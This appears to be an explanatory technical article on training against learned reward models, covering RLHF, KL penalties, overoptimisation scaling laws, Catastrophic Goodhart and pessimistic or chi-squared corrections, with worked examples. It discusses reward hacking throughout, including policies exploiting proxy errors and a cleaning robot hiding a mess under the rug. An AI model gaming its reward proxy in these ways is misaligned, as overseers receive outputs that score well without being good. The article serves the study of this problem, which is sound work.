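# Optimising against learned proxies for expensive evaluations: when training still reaches the true optimum

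## The problem: a costly evaluation and a cheap learned stand-in

A learned proxy is a function that predicts the result of an expensive evaluation and takes little compute to run. Developers use one when they want to train a system to do well on the evaluation but cannot run it every time training needs a score. They collect a limited number of evaluation results, fit the proxy to them, and train the system to score well according to the proxy.

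Writers on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) also call the costly evaluation the true reward, and writers on optimisation call it the true objective. The learned function that stands in for it is called the proxy, or in engineering the surrogate. Because the two functions differ, a system with the best possible proxy score may fall short of the best possible score on the costly evaluation. How far short it falls depends largely on where the proxy is wrong, and on whether new costly evaluations are used to correct the proxy during training.

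### Why training cannot call the costly evaluation every time

Dario Amodei and colleagues illustrated the difficulty in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the room in detail for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

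If a training run produces one million outputs and a careful judgement of each takes five minutes, judging them all would take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work for one person. Buying human judgements is also expensive, and training cannot stop at each step to wait for them. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a smaller contract for human preference data, which costs about $500,000 and delivers the data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches.

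In an informal 2016 essay, Paul Christiano proposed treating this as a separate learning problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* draws heavily on his essay. The system sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), but its performance counts on all of them. In the active version, the system chooses which episodes to request a reward for, while in the random version they are picked at random. The system could ignore the unscored episodes and learn from the rest, but this would usually be very slow. The aim is to learn almost as fast and reliably as if every episode had a score. As a first test, the paper suggests giving a simple control system its reward on a random 10% of episodes.

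Much of the work in this setting is finding proxies and learning when to trust them. The cleaning robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the detailed inspection well, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is almost as accurate.

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) formalised the idea in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on simulated robots. The robot could practise in two sets of environments, but the experimenters could measure the reward in only one. Fitting a reward function where the reward was known, then training on its predictions in the other environments, often worked better than transferring the trained behaviour directly. But the robot met different situations in the new environments, where the fitted reward function might not be accurate. They got better results by continuing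 to revise the reward function while the robot practised there. This was an early sign of a problem with most uses of proxies, because training takes the system into situations where nobody has checked the proxy.

The simplest proposal, which appears in the Alignment Forum post *Reward engineering*, is to train a model to predict human judgements and use the predictions in place of real feedback. This is now ordinary practice for language models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* that these reward models distil human judgement, so developers can pay for a set of labels once and spread the cost over all the scores the model later produces. AISI adds that such a proxy is inherently imperfect and that a system in training can game it.

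### Policies, reward models and human feedback

A policy is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible output y for each input x. A reward model is a proxy that takes an input and an output and returns a number r(x, y). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

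Human judges usually compare two outputs, since people find it easier to say which answer is better than to grade each on a scale. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), the probability that a judge prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

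Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the judges' recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, preferred output) − r(x, rejected output)) over all the comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a given input leaves the sum unchanged. The scores therefore rank the outputs for an input and show how far apart they are, but they don't measure absolute quality.

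The formula also assumes that a single number underlies each judgement. According to *Lecture 8*, a set of slides for Lambert's *RLHF Book*, that number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the judge's psychology and the effects of the interface.

Most RLHF schemes also limit how far the policy may move from a reference policy, which is normally the model from which training starts. They measure the distance with the KL divergence:

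KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over outputs y drawn from π,

where π is the current policy and π₀ the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference policy chooses between two answers with equal probability and the trained policy picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave 1% of the time, the divergence is about 4.6 nats. Training then maximises

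average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Developers use the penalty to discourage reward hacking (high scores for outputs that are not actually good) and to preserve the model's command of language, the two purposes given in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025).

The penalty also changes which policy is optimal. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), so it still gives some probability to lower-scoring outputs. Even with a flawless reward model, its expected reward is generally below the highest attainable. A theorem that RLHF reaches the optimum may therefore be weaker than it first appears, because it may apply only to the optimum of the penalised objective.

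Training on a learned reward can work nearly as well as training on the true one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead asked people to compare video clips of one to two seconds, and fitted a reward model to the answers. They checked the results against each task's known reward, which they had hidden from the system. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the curves for human feedback come from single runs. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, results ranged from better than ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro to a failure to get past the first level of Qbert. The team kept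 updating the reward model with human comparisons of the system's latest behaviour, so these results are not evidence that a reward model fitted once would do as well.

### What "converges" can mean

A claim that a training method converges can mean at least four things. Let J be a policy's average score on the costly evaluation, and let J_max be the highest J that any available policy could achieve.

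Reaching the global optimum means that J approaches J_max as training continues. This is the strongest claim, and it can rarely be proved for large neural networks without strong assumptions.

Reaching a stationary point means that the gradient of J, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, approaches zero. That point may be only a local optimum, like the top of a hill that isn't the highest one. A stationary point is guaranteed to be the global optimum only if J has a suitable shape, such as a single smooth dome.

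Regret is the total shortfall over all rounds of training, where the shortfall in each round is J_max − J for the policy used in that round. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, it is 10 after 100 rounds, an average of 0.1 per round, and 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01. Such a guarantee implies that some of the policies used during training were close to optimal, but the last one need not be.

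The weakest of the four claims is that training settles within a fixed distance of the optimum, and further steps do not bring it closer. How useful this is depends on that distance, which usually grows with the error in the proxy.

It also matters whether a claim is about the proxy or the costly evaluation, because a correct proof that training reaches the proxy's global optimum may establish little about the evaluation.

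### A toy case

Take a system with a single adjustable number, w. The costly evaluation assigns it a loss (a score where lower is better) of (w − 1)², so the best setting is w = 1. The proxy is slightly off and assigns a loss of (w − 0.8)². Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the proxy loss. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.8. Starting from w = 2, training runs as follows:

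| Step | w | Proxy loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.440 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.292 | 0.242 | 0.085 |
| 8 | 1.001 | 0.041 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.814 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.040 |

The proxy loss falls at every step. The true loss falls almost to zero at step 8, then climbs and settles at 0.04. The later part of the run is a small example of overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps improving while the true result gets worse. If the run started at w = 0 instead, the true loss would fall to 0.04 without ever rising, and a developer who checked only whether the true loss was falling would see nothing wrong.

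Training has settled at w = 0.8, only within a fixed distance of the true optimum. This point is not stationary for the true loss, which still has a slope of −0.4 there. Regret grows by 0.04 each round, and more steps on the same proxy cannot help. A better proxy would reduce the error. If further evaluations of the true loss moved the proxy's minimum to 0.95, the final true loss would drop to 0.0025.

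### Two gaps

The toy case includes only the gap between the proxy and the costly evaluation. There is also a gap between the costly evaluation and what people really want. The phrase "true reward" tends to obscure this second gap, since a careful human judgement is "true" only by convention. Suppose people would choose w = 1.1 on full reflection. A method that drives the true loss to zero would still stop at w = 1, 0.1 away from that setting, even though its convergence proof is valid.

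AISI makes a similar division when it lists the obstacles to reward modelling. Generalisation error occurs when the reward model scores new outputs wrongly. Label error comes from the limits of human judgement, for instance when judges see only part of what happened or have too little time to check it. More labels from the same judges can reduce generalisation error, but if the judges share a blind spot, the reward model will learn it.

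Amodei and colleagues argued that a cleaning robot with a reliable but infrequent true evaluation would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because hiding it breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. The argument holds if that evaluation includes looking under the rug. If it doesn't, hiding the mess scores well on both it and the proxy, and no way of combining the two will discourage the robot from doing so.

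### Ways to spend a limited number of costly evaluations

Methods for narrowing the gap between a learned proxy and the evaluation it approximates differ mainly in when they run that evaluation and how they use the result.

- Some developers spend the whole budget at the start. They collect labels, fit the proxy, freeze it and train against it.
- Engineers often use the costly evaluation to accept or reject steps. The proxy suggests a new design, the engineers run the real simulation on it, and they keep the design only if the real result is good enough.
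- Others use a small number of costly evaluations to estimate the proxy's error, and then correct its gradients or scores by that estimate.
- Developers can return to the judges at intervals, collect labels on what the policy now produces, and retrain the proxy.
- They can also explore, which means spending evaluations on outputs whose quality is uncertain, including outputs that the current policy would seldom produce.

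A single scheme can combine several of these. Christiano and colleagues retrained their reward model throughout. They also trained several reward predictors and sent people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. Choosing clips this way made results worse on some tasks, and the researchers regarded it as a crude substitute for estimating how useful each answer would be.

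## A reward model trained once and then frozen

When developers use all their expensive evaluations before training and then freeze the reward model, any mistake in it remains for the whole run. Researchers had often seen such runs go wrong, but measuring the effect carefully takes more human labels than most can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human judges with a model.

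### An experiment with a simulated judge

The simulated judge was a gold reward model, a fixed model with 6 billion parameters whose score counted as the true reward. The team used it to label pairs of answers to the same prompt, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, set 10% aside for testing, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the proxies were smaller than the judge to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

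The team then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, here with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The team recorded the gold score throughout but did not optimise for it.

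One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The highest out of 100 was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are noisy, though, and the highest out of 30,000 was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was above the sponge's.

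### The overoptimisation curve

When Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, a clear pattern appeared. The proxy score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score over the starting policy closely followed these two curves:

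best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are positive numbers that the team fitted to the data. The first term describes the early improvement, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Optimising beyond that point makes the answers worse than they were before optimisation began. These values are only for illustration, since d = 5 means 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The largest run in the experiment used 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

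For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain at that point is b × e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.4 when d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. Because a/b is in the exponent, small improvements in the proxy can move the peak a long way. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain there to about 1.8.

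The team chose these formulas from several candidates because they fitted best, and did not derive them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold near the start of training.

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

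KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence for the same improvement, although the methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score. The best-of-n figures are also flawed, because the team calculated them with the common formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each with 50% probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when every answer is very improbable, as is usual for long texts.

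### Why the true reward falls

A proxy can be wrong without producing this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every output. This proxy ranks outputs in the same order as the true reward, so the output with the best proxy score also has the highest true reward.

Random error does not have to cause a fall either. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus an error, that both follow normal distributions, and that the error is independent of the true reward. If an output's proxy score is s points above average, Gao and colleagues show that its true reward is on average

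s × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

points above average. If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained on the proxy is real. The policy improves less than the proxy score suggests, but it keeps improving. Since the gold score in their experiment did fall, the proxies' errors must have been of some other kind.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) attributes the fall to dependence between the error and the true reward, and gives an example of how this can happen even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In the example, the proxy scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. There are many mediocre outputs, and a few receive enormous scores by luck. As the developer selects for higher proxy scores, these lucky mediocre outputs come to dominate the selection, and its average true reward falls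 back to that of an ordinary output.

Gao and colleagues think most of the fall in their experiment happened because optimisation moved the policy's outputs away from those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to reward length in general. The policy will then write longer and longer answers, well past the point where extra length helps. This can happen even if the proxy has a low error rate on the original comparisons, because they contain few of the outputs that heavy optimisation produces.

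### What the KL penalty changed

Developers often add a KL penalty to the objective to try to prevent this. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty also made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would.

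The penalty determined where on the curve training ended, but it did not raise the curve. The team warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how fast the policy can move away from its own recent versions, so even the runs with no explicit penalty were somewhat restrained. To end training at the peak, a developer still has to locate it, using either more expensive evaluations or a reliable prediction. Raising the curve takes a better proxy or more cautious use of the proxy, such as lowering the scores of outputs whose reward is uncertain or combining several reward models.

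### What a fixed number of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The theory assumes a large set of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses, then picks a response relevant to the prompt. Two separate arguments limit how much better than average its choice can be, and the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

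One argument uses only the KL budget. A starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards gets the average reward. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far the average of any quantity can rise when a probability distribution moves by K nats. Applied to normally distributed rewards, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So a policy that moves K nats cannot gain more than this, however good the data is.

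The other argument uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has no information about any other response, so picking one of those earns it the average reward. The best it can hope for is to pick the highest-reward response among those that appear in the data and are relevant to the prompt, and there are on average at most 2pM of these. The expected maximum of N normally distributed numbers is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this calculation gives

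gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This limit applies to any method of fitting a proxy, and also to methods that use the comparisons directly. A frozen reward model therefore generally cannot reach the true optimum in this setting. For example, if there are a trillion responses, all of them relevant, and the developer has 100,000 comparisons, the best response is about 7σ above average, but no policy can expect to gain more than 4.9σ.

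When the amount of data limits the gain and every comparison is relevant (p = 1), the gain is proportional to √log M, so doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 would increase the gain by only about 15%. The same theory suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 fully relevant comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one cannot add much.

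Aouad and colleagues also gave a method that comes within a factor of about √2 of their limit when M and K are large. It compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, which is enough to rank the whole group, and then picks from the relevant ones while staying within the KL budget. The proxy in this construction is the expected true reward given the data, so a policy's average proxy score equals its average true reward, and optimising the proxy too hard brings no benefit but does no harm. This suggests that overoptimisation comes from flaws in proxies as developers fit them in practice, and not only from a shortage of data.

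The proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which responses the prompt will make relevant. Otherwise, a developer could compare only responses already known to be good, and the responses in the data would be better than average from the start. A developer who returns to the judges with the outputs of a partly trained policy does something similar, so the limit does not cover retraining. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from one response to another to some extent, so they could do better than the formula suggests.

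In the experimental test, the gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team trained each proxy size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's peak gold score. They repeated this with a second method, which reweights the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A curve of the form a + b√log M accounted for 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R²). When noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference, the curve accounted for 94.7% to 96.3%.

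These fits are much stronger evidence for slow, logarithmic growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M fitted about as well as growth proportional to √log M, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992. Doubling the gain would require raising M to M² if the gain is proportional to log M, but to M⁴ if it is proportional to √log M. The two larger proxies favoured √log M when the labels were free of noise. All the fits included a free constant a, so the measured gains need not follow the fourth-power rule exactly. The team found each peak from the gold scores, which a developer with no evaluations left could not do. They did not train any policies, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

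### Why a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that accuracy is not enough, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a policy gives each of two answers 50% probability. One reward model scores the better answer 1 and the worse answer 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models rank the answers correctly, so both are perfectly accurate. The gradient that pushes the policy towards the better answer is proportional to the difference in score, so it is 50 times smaller with the second model.

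Razin and colleagues measured this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over outputs drawn from the current policy. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average starting variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. They also proved that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than all the others, and ranks the rest almost entirely wrongly. This second proof covers only a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every output.

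Multiplying all the scores by a constant to remedy this did not change the results in preliminary experiments, and it also multiplies the noise in the gradient estimates. The harder cases are reward models that give widely varying scores to outputs the policy almost never produces, but nearly equal scores to the outputs it does produce. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another.

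In the main experiment, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the simulated judge. They put all the scores on a common scale. The proxies differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own outputs.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
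| Proxy, no comparisons from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with the scores pushed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The last of these raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Over the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. These correlations come from only seven reward functions, one of which the team had built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

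The proxies lost their advantage with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. Variance therefore affects the speed of training, but the proxy's errors still limit how much training can raise the true reward. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in creative writing. The judges were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But policies trained against the frozen verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters,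 the policy's rating peaked at 961 under the verdict-only judge. Under the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ratings also come from a simulated judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. A limited check with a different model was inconclusive.

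### Evidence from human judges

The measurements above all rely on simulated judges, so they show how well a proxy can stand in for another model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran a similar test with people. They paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, fitted a reward model to the results and optimised against it with several methods, including best-of-n and PPO. Human judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of a fixed reference model. As optimisation continued, the trained models' win rate rose and then fell. Overoptimisation therefore also occurs with human judges, although this experiment did not test the exact formulas.

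The team also tried to reproduce the result with simulated judges. A pool of 13, with 25% of their labels flipped at random, led to the same rise and fall. A single GPT-4 judge did not, even though it agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did. GPT-4 was much more consistent than people, with a single judgement differing from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for humans. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse, which causes overoptimisation to start sooner.

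Inconsistent labelling cannot be the whole explanation, since the gold model used by Gao and colleagues was perfectly consistent and the gold score still fell. But it does affect how far simulated results carry over to people. A developer who had tested only with the GPT-4 judge would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it can with human judges.

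## Correcting a frozen reward model without new evaluations

A developer who has used up the evaluation budget can still change how training uses the reward model, by penalising outputs that the data covers poorly, stopping early, or combining several reward models. Some of these methods are proven to produce a policy that does nearly as well on the true reward as the policies that the existing data covers well, but the optimal policy may not be one of those.

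### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mediocre | 49.99% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bad | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

On answers from the reference policy, the proxy's average error is 0.0001 and its correlation with the true reward is 0.999. But the policy with the highest proxy score always gives the bad answer. That policy's true reward is 0, compared with 0.6 for the reference policy and 0.8 for the best policy. Testing the proxy on a few thousand fresh answers from the reference policy would probably not reveal the problem, because the bad answer is unlikely to be among them.

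The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy π has moved towards outputs that the reference policy π₀ rarely produces:

C(π) = the average of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over outputs y drawn from π.

It equals 1 for the reference policy and 10,000 for the policy that always gives the bad answer, so a high value means poor coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this quantity to limit how much a reward model's error can grow during training. In simplified form,

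average error under π ≤ √C(π) × root-mean-square error under π₀.

In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and √C(π) is 100, so the limit is 1, which equals the proxy's error on the bad answer.

Under a KL penalty, the same move counts as only 9.2 nats. With a coefficient β of 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective gives the bad answer 0.14% of the time, which does little harm. With β = 0.02, it gives the bad answer 81.5% of the time. If the proxy scored the bad answer 2 instead of 1, the best policy with β = 0.1 would give it 97% of the time. A safe β therefore depends on the proxy's worst errors, which the developer does not know.

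### Maximising a lower bound on the reward

One response is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward that is consistent with the data. (Exploration methods often do the opposite and favour uncertain outputs.) Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved when this works for a simple kind of reward. They assume that each output has d known features and that its true reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights are unknown. Their method has four steps:

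1. Fit the weights to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary reward-model training.
2. Find all the weights that the data cannot confidently rule out. This set is narrow for features that often differed between the compared outputs, and wide for the others.
3. For each policy, calculate the lowest expected reward that any weights in the set would give it.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

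A constructed problem with four answers and two relevant features is meant to show that the pessimistic steps matter. The first feature lowers an answer's score by 1 point and the second raises it by 0.1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The judges compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B has a 27% chance of beating C even though B is worse. If B wins, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy that maximises the fitted reward picks A or B, both of which are at least 1 point worse than D. Comparing A with B more often cannot correct the mistake, because both answers have the first feature. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the shortfall is at least 0.1 however large n is.

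The pessimistic method heavily penalises A and B because only one comparison provides evidence about the first feature. D differs from C only in the second feature, which the comparisons of A with B have measured n − 1 times. The method can therefore identify D as a good answer even though no judge saw it, and the method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In general, when the comparisons vary in every feature direction, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

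c × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

Here c is a fixed constant, and γ gets exponentially smaller as the possible range of rewards grows. The last factor depends on coverage. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared outputs differed in each feature direction, φ* is the average feature vector of the optimal policy's outputs, and v is a baseline that the developer chooses, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The factor is small if the judges have compared many outputs that differ from each other in the same ways that the optimal policy's outputs differ from the baseline. If the factor stays bounded as comparisons are added, four times as many comparisons halve the limit, and the policy approaches the true global optimum.

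If the data covers the optimal policy poorly, the bound may be too large to be useful. But the bound also holds if any other policy replaces the optimal one, so the method still does nearly as well as the best policy that the data covers well. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under bounded coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

This result is much more optimistic than the √log M limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for M comparisons, because their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent. Here, shared features allow the pessimistic method to judge answer D. How much a method can achieve with a fixed dataset therefore depends on how reliably rewards generalise from one output to another.

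The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. When the reward is not a weighted sum of known features, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error in the fitted parameters includes a term that does not vanish as n grows. Their algorithm may also be impossible to run directly on a neural network, so they suggest a penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical substitute. This leaves open whether the usual KL penalty is strong enough.

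### When a small KL divergence buys an enormous score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, so extreme errors are not very rare.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of a proxy score above t is 1/t³. A new policy could raise the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This would add about 15 to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above one million to 1 in 100,000 instead would also add about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A policy can reach any average proxy score with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired by shifting probability to outputs with ever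 higher scores, and shifting less of it.

This cannot happen with light-tailed scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average score by at most 0.55, and a divergence of 0.0003 nats by only about 0.02. So if the true reward is light-tailed but the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy scores and almost no gain in true reward. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

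Optimising the proxy works much better if its errors are light-tailed and also independent of the true reward. When the proxy score is the true reward plus such an error, the factor e^(proxy score/β) in the optimal KL-penalised policy splits into one factor for the reward and one for the error. The policy then selects for true reward as strongly as if the proxy had no error. Weakening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

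The team tested two open reward models for heavy tails. One was Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores for 16,000 sequences written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings were more ambiguous. The team also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. This suggests light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

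Capping the proxy score rules out heavy tails, but it doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. In the three-answer example, every proxy score lies between 0 and 1, and the policy with the highest proxy score is still the worst one.

### Chi-squared penalties

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. Training then maximises

average proxy score − β × C(π),

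where C(π) is the coverage coefficient, which equals the chi-squared divergence up to constants. It uses the ratio π/π₀ where the KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. The following figures show how often the optimal penalised policy gives the bad answer in the three-answer example:

| Proxy score of the bad answer | β | With a KL penalty | With a chi-squared penalty |
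|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 81.5% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 97.0% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.02 | Almost 100% | 0.32% |

The same β does not mean the same strength of penalty in the two columns, but the chi-squared penalty is much less sensitive to β and to the size of the error. If rewards span a range R, training can multiply an output's probability by up to about e^(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only by up to about 1 + R/β under a chi-squared penalty. Even with the chi-squared penalty, a proxy score of 1 for the bad answer would make the policy always give that answer once β fell to 0.00001.

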